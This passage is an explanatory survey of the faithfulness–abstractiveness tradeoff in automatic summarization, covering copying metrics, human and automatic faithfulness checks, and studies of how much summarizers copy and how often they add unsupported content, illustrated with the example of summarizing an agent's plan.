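# The faithfulness–abstractiveness tradeoff in automatic summarization

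## What faithfulness, copying and compression mean and how they are measured

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to turn a text into a shorter one that keeps its main content. Older programs mostly copied sentences from the source. Language models can write the summary in new words, which usually reads better but can add or alter information, and someone who reads only the summary cannot see where that happened. This affects an editor skimming wire reports, or a person who must approve an AI agent's plan after reading the agent's own summary of it. Deciding whether quoting or rewording is safer for such readers requires distinguishing how much the summary copies, how much it leaves out, and whether the source supports what it says.

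### Quoting, rewording, shortening and merging

An extractive summary copies words or sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary restates, merges or generalises the source in new wording. Most real summaries fall somewhere between the two. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million news articles with the summaries that staff at 38 publications had written for search engines and social media. The amount of copying varied a great deal between publications. BuzzFeed's summaries, for instance, rarely contained long copied phrases and often used words that were not in the article.

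The term "abstractive" tends to cover three different operations. Rewording replaces the source's words with others, shortening drops material, and merging (also called fusion) combines parts of several source sentences into one. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a reworded text can be as long as the original, and a writer can shorten or merge using only copied words. Jing's *Cut-and-Paste Text Summarization* found that professional abstractors often reuse the source's text but edit it, removing inessential phrases from a sentence ("sentence reduction") or joining sentences and phrases together ("sentence combination"). An error in a summary labelled abstractive may therefore come from the new words, the cut, or the join, and a rule that forbids new words addresses only the first of these.

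### Faithfulness

A summary is faithful when the source supports every claim in it. An unsupported claim, commonly called a hallucination, is one that the source contradicts or neither states nor implies. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), whose definitions much later work adopted, states explicitly that paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document are not hallucinations.

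Faithfulness is different from truth. One article used by Maynez and colleagues reported Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A summary that added "2016" was correct but unfaithful to the article. Conversely, a faithful summary of a false article repeats the falsehood. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, formalize the distinction by classifying a claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a body of evidence, which may be the source document or a dated reference for world knowledge. Faithfulness depends only on the source document. The literature does not always use these terms consistently. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, use "factuality" throughout to mean consistency with the input.

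Researchers disagree about whether a true addition should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues thought it should not, so long as it was correct and improved the summary. Their own annotation weakened the case, at least for the models of 2020, because more than 90% of the additions from outside the document were wrong. In FaithBench, a later set of human-labelled summaries described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked an addition "benign" if world knowledge supported it, "unwanted" if nothing did or the article contradicted it, and "questionable" if they could not decide. Accepting true additions seems hard to defend when the summary is of a plan. An agent that adds "the staging server is isolated from production" may be right, but the person approving the plan would assume the remark was part of it.

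Studies usually give one label to summary content that contradicts the source and content that is merely absent from it. Dreyer and colleagues told their annotators to answer "no" both when a summary placed a fire in Seattle and the article placed it in Portland, and when a summary gave the time of the fire and the article gave none. A reader can confirm a contradiction from one passage, but must search the whole source to confirm that a claim is absent. Maynez and colleagues instead classified errors by origin. Intrinsic errors misuse material in the document, and extrinsic errors bring in material from outside it. An intrinsic error does not always contradict the source. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article named him as a rival candidate. The error is intrinsic because every word came from the article, but Maynez and colleagues objected only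 that the article does not confirm the claim.

Faithfulness also puts no demand on what a summary leaves out. A single true sentence drawn from a long and alarming document is faithful.

### Measuring copying and compression

The standard measures of copying come from Grusky and colleagues. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the source. If there is one, the run becomes a copied fragment and the procedure jumps to the word after it. If there is none, the word counts as new. Write f for a fragment, |f| for its length in words, |S| for the length of the summary and |A| for the length of the source. Then:

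- copy coverage = (sum of |f| over all fragments) / |S|
- copy density = (sum of |f|² over all fragments) / |S|
- compression = |A| / |S|

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that lie in copied fragments, so it runs from 0 to 1. Density is the average length of the copied fragment each summary word belongs to, counting new words as zero, and it has no fixed upper limit. A ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has coverage 0.7 and density (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. In the Newsroom collection, the average article had 659 words and the average summary 27, a compression ratio of about 25.

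The source in this example is a 19-word plan: "Copy the customer table to the staging server, then delete the old backups after the copy has been checked." Summary A, "The agent will delete the old backups after checking the copy", has 11 words. Ignoring capitals, its copied fragments are "the", "delete the old backups after" and "the copy", with lengths 1, 5 and 2. Its coverage is 8/11, its density is (1 + 25 + 4)/11 = 30/11, and it is correct. Summary B, "delete the old backups", is a single four-word fragment, so its coverage is 1 and its density is 16/4 = 4. It omits the condition that someone must check the copy first. The table adds two more summaries written for this example.

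| Summary | Coverage | Density | Compression | Does the plan support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The agent will delete the old backups after checking the copy" | 0.73 | 2.73 | 1.7 | Yes |
| B: "delete the old backups" | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.8 | Yes, but the condition is gone |
| C: "delete the customer table" | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.8 | No |
| D: "Outdated backups get removed once the duplicate is verified" | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.1 | Yes |

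Summary C joins "delete the" to "customer table" and so becomes an instruction to delete the data that the plan was meant to copy, yet its coverage is perfect. Grusky and colleagues gave this kind of rearrangement as their reason for adding density, and C does score lower on density than B, which is an unbroken quotation. But D, which is entirely correct, scores far lower than C, so any density cut-off that rejects C also rejects D. Annotators might even disagree about B, since an unconditional order to delete is stronger than a conditional one. Measures of copying cannot detect when verbatim text misleads, because they count words and do not test meaning.

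(One trap for anyone who recomputes these figures: the pseudocode printed in *Newsroom* has a comparison that skips one-word matches, although the description in the prose counts them. Under the pseudocode Summary A would score 7/11 and 29/11.)

An older and simpler measure is the share of novel n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and it is novel if it does not occur in the source. In Summary A, 3 of 11 single words, 5 of 10 word pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 6 of 8 runs of four are novel. The share rises quickly with n because a single changed word makes every n-gram that contains it novel.

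Dreyer and colleagues combined several of these ideas into one score, MINT, which stands for "metric for lexical independence of generated text":

- MINT = 1 − harmonic mean of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, lcsr)

Here pₙ is the share of the summary's n-grams that occur in the source. The last term, lcsr, is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the length of the summary. A common subsequence is a series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. This term is meant to detect long copies with small edits. In Dreyer and colleagues' example, a fifteen-word sentence about a supreme court is copied with "verdict" changed to "decision" and "which" changed to "that". Only 4 of the 12 four-word runs are unchanged, but 13 of the 15 words remain in order (the paper prints 12 instead of 13). Dreyer and colleagues left density out because it has no upper bound.

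For Summary A the five terms are 8/11, 5/10, 3/9, 2/8 and 8/11, which gives a MINT of about 57%. Summary B scores 0, as does any summary that copies whole sentences in their original order. Summary D has no word pair in common with the plan, so three of its terms are zero and the harmonic mean can't be calculated. Dreyer and colleagues smooth the counts to avoid this, and D then scores close to 100%. They also illustrate the score with three summaries of a news story about a panda cub's five-minute online debut, which score 46.1%, 67.2% and 79.5%. The two lower-scoring summaries are accurate, but the one at 79.5% wrongly describes the debut as the cub's birth.

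### How people and programs judge faithfulness

Word counts cannot settle whether a source supports a claim, so a person or a program has to read both texts. Researchers test every automatic method against labels from human annotators, whose procedures differ considerably. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators in two pilot rounds, had three of them mark the unsupported words in each of 2,500 summaries, and counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three marked the same word. Dreyer and colleagues hired untrained workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, showed them one summary sentence beside the nine source sentences most similar to it, and combined three answers. The workers' faithfulness rates agreed fairly well with those of professional news editors who had read the full texts, with a correlation of 0.88 over seven sets of 150 summaries.

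One unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful by definition, but annotators usually give a single verdict on the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators often pass a summary when most of it is right. They had five open-weight language models score each sentence in four well-known benchmarks, then tested whether the human verdicts correlated better with the average sentence score or the lowest. The average fitted better for all five models on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the other two. The correlations were low everywhere (0.47 at best), so a small manual audit gives stronger evidence. An annotator checked 78 sentences against the source, all from summaries that humans had passed and all objected to by all five models, and upheld the objection for 61 of them. This matters for safety because, if people who approve plans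 read the same way, one wrong step among many correct ones would often get through.

One family of automatic checks uses an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Maynez and colleagues found that the scores of such a model correlated at 0.43 with human faithfulness labels, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap with a human-written reference summary. They also pointed out that a system could easily game the check by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always implies.

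In question-answering checks, one model writes questions from the summary, another answers them from the source, and the check compares those answers with the summary. The correlation in the 2020 tests was only 0.04, which Maynez and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating across the steps. A summary containing an invented event can still yield a question that the source answers correctly. QAGS, a separate check built on the same idea, reached 0.44 on the 4,200 summaries that Dreyer and colleagues labelled, level with the best entailment-type method. Much of that correlation came from pooling two collections of news articles with very different error rates, and within each collection it was 0.27 or less.

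In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) plotted three entailment-type scores against copy coverage for a set of headline-writing models, and all three rose with copying. A system can therefore improve its score by quoting more, without getting better at rewording. These checks are also less accurate on heavily reworded summaries, where readers most need them.

The newest family of methods uses general language models as judges. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, which sells its own detector, compared judges and detectors on four human-labelled datasets. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, for which guessing gives 50%. No method averaged as much as 78%. On FaithBench, whose makers chose articles on which detectors disagreed, the best method reached 68.8%. Showing the judge nine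 other summaries of the same article with human annotations raised this to 84.0%, but annotated summaries aren't available for newly written text, such as a plan an agent has just produced.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the old human labels on two benchmarks 86% to 89% of the time. When both models disagreed with the label, two human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one benchmark and 87% on the other. That suggests some of the models' apparent errors are errors in the labels, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found. But the adjudicators had helped write the paper and could see the models' explanations, so the percentages probably overstate how often the models were right. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studied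 how much language-model judges contradict themselves between runs, found that how well a judge can stand in for a human varies greatly with the dataset.

All this makes it unsafe to compare faithfulness rates from different studies. Belikova and Rykov scored the same detector output against annotations of characters, words, entities and sentences, using the usual metric for each, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00. Comparisons within a single study, with the same annotators and the same rule for combining their answers, are more reliable.

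### Novelty as a stand-in for unfaithfulness

Judging faithfulness is slow and uncertain, while counting words is quick, so it is tempting to judge faithfulness by counting words. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) do this openly in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*. They take c, the share of a summary's words or word pairs that also occur in the source, and compute (1 − c)³. Their "abstraction ratio" is this figure for the machine's summary divided by the figure for a human-written reference. When the ratio for word pairs exceeds 2, they label the summary "high hallucination risk". In a test on 50 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, 22 of the summaries by Pegasus, a model tuned to write one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, received this label. Katwe and colleagues write that this correctly identifies summaries in need of human verification.

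The paper by Katwe and colleagues contains no faithfulness labels, and no human checked the summaries it flags. Its evidence is that the scores separate two models that mostly copy from two that mostly reword, and that the ratio correlates only weakly with ROUGE (−0.28 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles). Neither result shows whether the flagged summaries contain unsupported claims. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on surface overlap and counts a meaning-preserving paraphrase as abstraction.

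The backup plan shows how the ratio can mislead. If Summary A is the human reference, its figure is 0.5³ = 0.125, because half of its word pairs are in the plan. Summary D is entirely correct but shares no word pair with the plan, so its ratio is 1/0.125 = 8, four times the threshold for high risk. Summary C, the instruction to delete the customer table, gets a ratio of 0 and the lowest possible risk because all its word pairs ("delete the", "the customer", "customer table") are in the plan.

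The choice of reference is also a problem. On XSum, a collection of BBC stories, the ratio flagged only 3 of 50 summaries by Pegasus, which was tuned for that dataset, as high risk. But Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the XSum references they read, so a summary can contain a good deal of invented material before it looks unusual by comparison.

Novelty has some value as a signal, since heavier rewording does go with more unsupported content on average. Katwe and colleagues could have tested how much it reveals about any one summary, because Dreyer and colleagues had already released human judgements for about 14,400 machine summaries. Of these, 10,200 came from the same kind of model at deliberately varied levels of rewording.

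## Comparisons of existing systems

The simplest way to test whether rewording goes with errors is to have people check the output of existing summarizers and see whether the systems that copy less make more unsupported claims. In such a comparison, researchers don't control how much each system copies. The amount of copying depends on the system's design, size and training data, any of which could also affect its errors.

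### Five summarizers on two news collections

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compares the faithfulness and abstractiveness of five summarizers published between 2017 and 2019, all far weaker than current models. PGC writes word by word and can copy a word from the article at any step. FASTRL selects sentences and then rewrites them. BOTTOMUP selects the words it may copy before it writes the summary. TCONV has no copying component. BERTSUM builds on BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of general text, and was trained first to select sentences and then to write summaries.

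The systems were trained and tested on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail has about 288,000 training examples, and its summaries are the bullet-point highlights of each article. XSum has about 204,000, and each summary is the single sentence that introduces a BBC story. Durmus and colleagues ran four of the systems on CNN/DailyMail and three on XSum, and found that the choice of collection affected copying more than the choice of system did. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, PGC copied 35% of its summary sentences whole and took another 34% from a continuous part of a source sentence. Only 7% of its trigrams (three-word sequences) were novel. When trained on XSum, it copied no sentences in either way, and 91% of its trigrams were novel.

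For the human evaluation, Durmus and colleagues drew 1,000 sentences from each combination of system and dataset. They left out sentences that exactly matched a source sentence or an unbroken piece of one, because they considered these very likely to be faithful. Five annotators first judged, without seeing the article, whether each sentence made sense, because annotators in a pilot could not agree on whether sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3" were faithful. From the sentences that at least four of the five could understand, the researchers sampled 200 per combination, and annotators compared these with the article. If they judged a sentence unfaithful, they also said whether its information was absent from the article or conflicted with it. The faithfulness score is the percentage of annotators who answered "faithful", averaged over the sentences.

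| Collection | System | Verbatim sentences left out | Novel trigrams in the rest | Faithful | Annotators in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PGC | 70% | 13% | 70% | 77% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FASTRL | 49% | 50% | 68% | 77% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BOTTOMUP | 26% | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSUM | 14% | 39% | 95% | 95% |
| XSum | PGC | 0% | 97% | 40% | 72% |
| XSum | TCONV | 0% | 99% | 39% | 70% |
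| XSum | BERTSUM | 0% | 98% | 61% | 70% |

Systems were generally less faithful when they copied less, a pattern now called the tradeoff. Annotators judged 64% to 95% of the sentences faithful on CNN/DailyMail, where the systems copied a lot, and 39% to 61% on XSum, where they copied very little. PGC and BERTSUM were tested on both datasets, and each scored at least 30 points lower on XSum. Across all seven rows of the table, the correlation between novel trigrams and faithfulness is about −0.73.

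Summaries contradicted the article more often on CNN/DailyMail. BOTTOMUP, for example, wrote that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth. On XSum, the systems more often invented information. One summary reported that the basketball player Odom had been found dead in a helicopter crash, although the article said his condition was unknown.

### The exception inside CNN/DailyMail

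The pattern disappears within CNN/DailyMail. Novel trigrams made up 39% of the trigrams in BERTSUM's sentences and 13% in PGC's, but annotators judged 95% of BERTSUM's sentences faithful, against 70% of PGC's. FASTRL had the most novel trigrams of the four systems and scored about the same as PGC on faithfulness. With 200 sentences per system, a gap of two points could easily be chance. The correlation between novel trigrams and faithfulness across the four systems is 0.02.

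The obvious explanation is that BERTSUM was a better model. It had been pretrained on far more text, and annotators judged its sentences meaningful more often than those of any other system on both datasets. On XSum, 90% of the votes on its sentences were for "meaningful", compared with 66% for PGC and 71% for TCONV.

The novelty measure may also play a part, since it counts both new words and deletions as novelty. Durmus and colleagues give the example "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers", which a system can produce by deleting words from a longer source sentence. Two of its four trigrams are novel although every word comes from the source. More than half of BERTSUM's sentences on CNN/DailyMail were deletions of this kind from a single source sentence. Excluding verbatim sentences, about two fifths of PGC's sentences combined pieces of several source sentences, compared with about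 a quarter of BERTSUM's. Durmus and colleagues cite Lebanoff and colleagues (2019), who found that errors are especially frequent in such combined sentences, so PGC's low novelty score may partly reflect badly combined quotations. FASTRL does not fit this explanation, however, because it mostly deleted words and still scored only 68% for faithfulness.

Because the scores exclude verbatim sentences, they don't directly show whether quoting is safer. PGC's score of 70%, for example, covers only the 30% of its sentences that were not straight quotations. If every excluded sentence was faithful, then about 91% of PGC's whole output was faithful, compared with 84% of FASTRL's, 73% of BOTTOMUP's and 96% of BERTSUM's. This estimate is rough because it ignores the sentences that made no sense, and because verbatim text can also mislead. On these figures, the more the three older systems quoted, the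 more faithful they were. But BERTSUM quoted least and was still the most faithful, so a better model improved faithfulness at least as much as heavy quotation did.

### Reworded text is harder to judge

Annotators disagreed more about the heavily reworded XSum summaries than about the CNN/DailyMail ones. On average, 70% to 72% of annotators chose the majority answer on XSum, compared with 76% to 77% for three systems on CNN/DailyMail and 95% for BERTSUM. With only two possible answers, this share cannot fall below 50%. Durmus and colleagues concluded that people, too, have more trouble catching errors in heavily reworded text. The disagreement also makes the XSum scores less exact, because each score averages votes and guesses by unsure annotators pull it towards 50%.

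Durmus and colleagues compared several automatic faithfulness checks with human judgements on 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail and 286 from XSum. Their own question-answering check, FEQA, had a correlation of 0.32 with the human scores on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, where no other check had a significant correlation. An entailment model had correlations of only 0.03 and −0.06, although Maynez and colleagues got their best results in the same year from a check of that type. Durmus and colleagues suspect that entailment models of the time relied on words shared by the article and the summary. Their entailment model gave a score of 73% to the claim that inspectors had rated a hospital ward "inadequate", when the article said only that staff were under considerable pressure.

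Durmus and colleagues also tested ROUGE as a check on faithfulness, using the word overlap between each summary sentence and the article's sentences as a crude measure of copying. It correlated with faithfulness at only 0.12 to 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail and not at all on XSum. Within a single dataset, then, overlap is a poor predictor of whether a particular non-verbatim sentence is faithful. The XSum result may reflect how little overlap varies there, since nearly every sentence is heavily reworded. The findings are still a reason not to use overlap to decide which individual summaries to trust.

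### What else differs between the collections

In the data of Durmus and colleagues, the large difference in copying is between the two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so any other difference between them could have caused the drop in faithfulness. CNN/DailyMail articles and summaries are longer on average. XSum also requires a one-sentence summary of the whole story, which forces a system to leave out and merge more.

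The most serious problem is the reference summaries, the human-written examples from which the systems learned. Journalists often put a full name, place or date in the opening sentence of a story and don't repeat it later. If that sentence serves as the reference and the rest of the story as the source, the reference contains facts that the source lacks. This would account for much of the unsupported content that Maynez and colleagues found in most XSum references. A system trained on such examples learns to supply a plausible name or date even when the article contains none. If that is the main cause, the errors on XSum come from the training examples and merely coincide with the rewording. Invention was the more common error on XSum, which fits this explanation but also fits the view that free rewording leads to invention. The data of Durmus and colleagues can't distinguish the two.

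The same problem has turned up with recent models, in a different form. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares summaries by people and by five language models on several collections. One of them, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience. When the automatic checkers could use only the paper as evidence, the human summaries scored below all five models. When the checkers could also search the web, the order reversed. The human writers had added background that was true but not in the paper, while the models stayed closer to the source. Anyone who plotted faithfulness against rewording in this collection would find the human summaries at the bad end. They would be there because their writers had explained the science, which is a reasonable thing to do for a general reader. (On the other four collections, restricting the evidence to the source did not change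 the main findings.)

In the summary of a plan, adding true information that the plan doesn't contain does count as an error, but it is a separate problem from bad paraphrase. An instruction to add nothing might prevent most of these errors without requiring quotation.

### Newer models, with copying measured

Today's language models mostly write summaries from instructions instead of imitating one news site's summaries, so the flaws of XSum matter less for them. Much of the evidence that covers both copying and errors in these models comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. As in summarization, the answer should contain only what the passages support.

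Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to the 839 questions in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked the unsupported words in each answer. They plotted the copy coverage and copy density of each model's answers beside the rate of unsupported content. The models with higher coverage and density had less unsupported content. Long and colleagues treat this as a sign that copying reduces hallucination, and they went on to test the idea by prompting models to copy more.

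The plot is weak evidence for a causal claim. The comparison covers about 5,000 answers but only six models, and with six points a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Three of the models are different sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). The others are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, so all six date from 2023 or earlier. Part of the relationship also comes from how the rate of unsupported words is calculated. Annotators will rarely mark copied words as unsupported, so a model that adds quotations to its answers will have a lower rate even if its own sentences are no better.

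Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, avoid this last problem by scoring copied and self-written sentences separately. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim runs of five or more words from the passages. In RAGTruth's human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, against 12.2% of self-written ones. Pham and colleagues also sampled eight answers per question from four newer open-weight models on four sets of questions. An automatic checker rated self-written sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the set, and two other checkers found a gap in almost every case.

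They also write down how copying enters an overall score. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, s_a the share of self-written sentences that they support, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. Then:

- faithfulness = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

In RAGTruth's human labels, 87.8% of reworded sentences and 98.1% of copied sentences are faithful to the source. At these rates, a model that never copied would score 87.8%, and one that copied half its sentences would score about 93%, even though its rewording was no more reliable. Two systems with the same overall score may therefore differ a lot in how reliable their rewording is.

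The gap between 1.9% and 12.2% probably overstates the effect of copying itself, because models copy selectively. A model can copy when a passage contains a sentence that answers the question. It has to write its own sentence to combine passages or draw a conclusion, which is harder to do correctly. Pham and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and those that copied more got higher faithfulness scores for every model and every set of questions. This comparison removes differences between questions, but not differences between the points within an answer.

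Comparing the four models with each other gives the opposite result. The first two columns of figures below are averages over five question sets, with a language model from another family judging the errors. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every copied sentence is correct and the share of copied words equals the share of copied sentences.

| Model | Words in copied runs | Self-written sentences unsupported | All sentences unsupported (estimate) |
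|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 4.7% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30% | 7.0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 17.9% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 24.9% | 15% |

The models that copied most also made the most errors in the sentences they wrote themselves, and copying did not make up for those errors. Llama-3.2-3B copied 40% of its words and would still have about five times the overall error rate of Qwen3.5-9B. BERTSUM and PGC showed the same pattern among older systems. Within one model, a copied sentence is safer than a self-written one, but a weak model can copy a lot and still be less faithful than a strong model that rewords. The apparent effect of copying in a comparison across models may therefore depend mostly on which models are included. Four models from two families are too few to support a stronger conclusion, as were the six in RAGTruth.

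The task also matters. Pham and colleagues' models made the most errors and copied least on the same two question sets, ELI5 (which asks for simple explanations) and ExpertQA (questions from specialists). Good answers to these questions can't simply be quoted from the passages, which contain no suitable sentences. A plot that pooled all five sets would show errors rising as copying falls, partly because of the difficulty of the questions.

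Few studies measure both copying and errors in unmodified models from 2025 or 2026. Pham and colleagues' largest model has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it writes answers to questions rather than summaries. *Not too long do read* (2025) covers one-line summaries of scientific papers and reports that human writers used more words and phrases absent from the source than any of the language models tested. Llama 4 and gpt-oss came closest to the human writers, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 relied more on copying. That comparison covers vocabulary and does not measure which models made more errors. *BLooP* (2026) measures copying and faithfulness together in summaries, but only after changing how the model chooses its words, so it is an experiment rather than a comparison of existing systems. There is therefore little direct observational evidence for or against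 the tradeoff in summaries written by the largest current models.

### Error rates in recent models, with copying unmeasured

Benchmarks of unsupported content in recent models are much easier to find. Three of the best known come wholly or partly from Vectara, which sells detectors and so has a commercial interest in people taking the problem seriously. These benchmarks give a rough idea of how often current models add unsupported content, but none measures how much the models copy.

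In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li, et al., 2024), experts annotated summaries by ten models, giving each summary the label of its worst passage. The share of summaries with clearly unwanted additions ranged from 39% for GPT-4o to 74% for Command-R. When questionable and benign additions also counted, the range was 62% for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 93% for Command-R. The rates are high because FaithBench contains only hard cases, and Bao and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for ordinary text. The ranking also depends on which additions count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of clearly unwanted additions, but it often added true background and tied for seventh when all three kinds counted.

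FaithBench reports error rates for ten models but does not measure how much each one reworded its source, so the two cannot be compared. The closest evidence is a remark about annotation. Bao and colleagues found modern language models "very abstractive", so searching for matching words was of limited use in locating the relevant part of the article, and they built a tool that highlighted sentences with similar meaning instead. This suggests that someone who checks a reworded summary by searching the source for its words will often fail to find them.

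Tamber and colleagues used their annotation-guided judge to rank 12 models on a leaderboard in 2025. The models' overall error rates ran from 7.6% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 28.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but these cover question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. The rates were 7% to 15% on news summaries from RAGTruth and 25% to 51% on the FaithBench articles. Both sets are harder than average, in RAGTruth's case because Tamber and colleagues dropped every source for which no earlier model had made an error. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives a later version of the leaderboard, with rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

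Vectara also maintains its own leaderboard, and replaced the articles behind it in late 2025. The new set has more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara tells each model to summarize the passage concisely, using only what it contains and inferring nothing, in no more than 20% of its length. Vectara's own detection model then checks each summary for hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. More recent figures are available only second-hand, in CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), which quotes a Vectara snapshot from May 2026 with 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. If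 those figures are right, Vectara's detector still often found unsupported content in strong models' summaries this year.

The same model's error rate varies greatly with the test. On Vectara's old set of articles, which had a median length of about 217 words, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 0.7% and o3-mini (at its high reasoning setting) 0.8%, according to a copy of the August 12, 2025 table on Ecosyste.ms. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the same two models had rates of 7% and 8% on the RAGTruth summaries, and 29% and 35% on the FaithBench articles. The articles and the judges both differ, and it isn't possible to say how much each contributes. With differences this large, plotting copying in one study against error rates from another can't show anything about the tradeoff.

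Vectara's table records the average length of each model's summaries, which gives a rough idea of compression, but a 70-word summary could be three sentences copied from the article or three new ones. Tamber and colleagues concede that a system that copied part or all of the article would technically avoid hallucinations. Vectara's length limit prevents a model from returning the whole article, though it could still copy a few sentences. Detectors may also favor copying. The entailment-type scores that Ladhak and colleagues examined rose with copy coverage, and if Vectara's detector behaves the same way, a model that quotes heavily would look better than it should. A hallucination rate of 3.3% might therefore reflect careful rewording or a lot of quotation. Copy coverage would largely show which, and calculating it requires only the articles and summaries, but Vectara keeps its articles private,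 so only Vectara can do it.

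## Experiments that change how much a system copies

Changing how much one model copies isolates the effect of copying better than comparing different systems, which may also differ in quality. Researchers have done this by choosing the summaries the model learns from, penalizing copied phrases as it writes, or telling it to quote. All of these methods change more than copying, so how strongly a result supports a causal claim depends on what else changed.

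### Training on summaries that copy more or less

Ladhak and colleagues trained several versions of BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, on different parts of the same dataset. They sorted the training examples by the copy coverage of their human-written summaries and divided them into quarters, from Q1, whose summaries share the fewest words with their source, to Q4, whose summaries share the most. The model learns to reword when trained on Q1 and to copy when trained on Q4. No version was trained specifically for faithfulness.

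Ladhak and colleagues used two datasets. Gigaword has about 3.8 million examples, each pairing the first sentence of a news article with its headline. Wikihow has about a million, each pairing a paragraph of how-to instructions with a one-sentence summary. They avoided CNN/DailyMail because its summaries copy so much from the articles, and XSum because so many of its summaries contain unsupported content.

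Each version then summarized the same 200 articles. Three workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the article supported each summary, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of "supported" judgements.

| Training data | Gigaword coverage | Gigaword faithful | Wikihow coverage (as printed) | Wikihow faithful (as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 67.8% |
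| Q2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Q3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 80.4% |
| Q4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

On Gigaword, faithfulness rose by 17 points as coverage rose by 37. Most of the faithfulness gain came between Q1 and Q3, where coverage rose by 23 points and faithfulness by 15. From Q3 to Q4, coverage rose by another 13 points but faithfulness by only 2.5, a gain that could easily be chance with 200 articles.

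The paper probably swaps the two Wikihow columns. Its next table gives the figures for an ordinary model trained on all of Wikihow in the opposite order. Also, a later system that only chose among the four versions' summaries reached a coverage of 64%, which is hard to explain if the version that copied least already averaged 81%. If the columns are swapped, coverage rises from 68% to 91% and faithfulness from 81% to 90%. Faithfulness rises with copying either way, but it rises by 0.38 points per point of coverage if the columns are swapped, close to Gigaword's 0.47, and by 2.6 points in the printed order.

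The versions often said nearly the same thing. For a Wikihow article on outsourcing, the Q1 version wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers", and the Q4 version wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work". Every word of the Q4 sentence occurs in the article, but Ladhak and colleagues consider the Q1 sentence faithful too. Rewording made errors more frequent on average, but not inevitable.

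### The control curve

The four versions show how faithful an ordinary BART model is at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues join these points into a control curve and judge other systems against it. They measure a system's coverage, find the curve's faithfulness at that coverage, and subtract it from the system's faithfulness. They call the difference effective faithfulness.

BART trained on all of Gigaword had a coverage of 76.1% and a faithfulness of 83.3%, while the tradeoff curve is at about 87.1% faithfulness for the same coverage. A new method that raised faithfulness from 83% to 87% without more copying would look like clear progress but would only match the curve.

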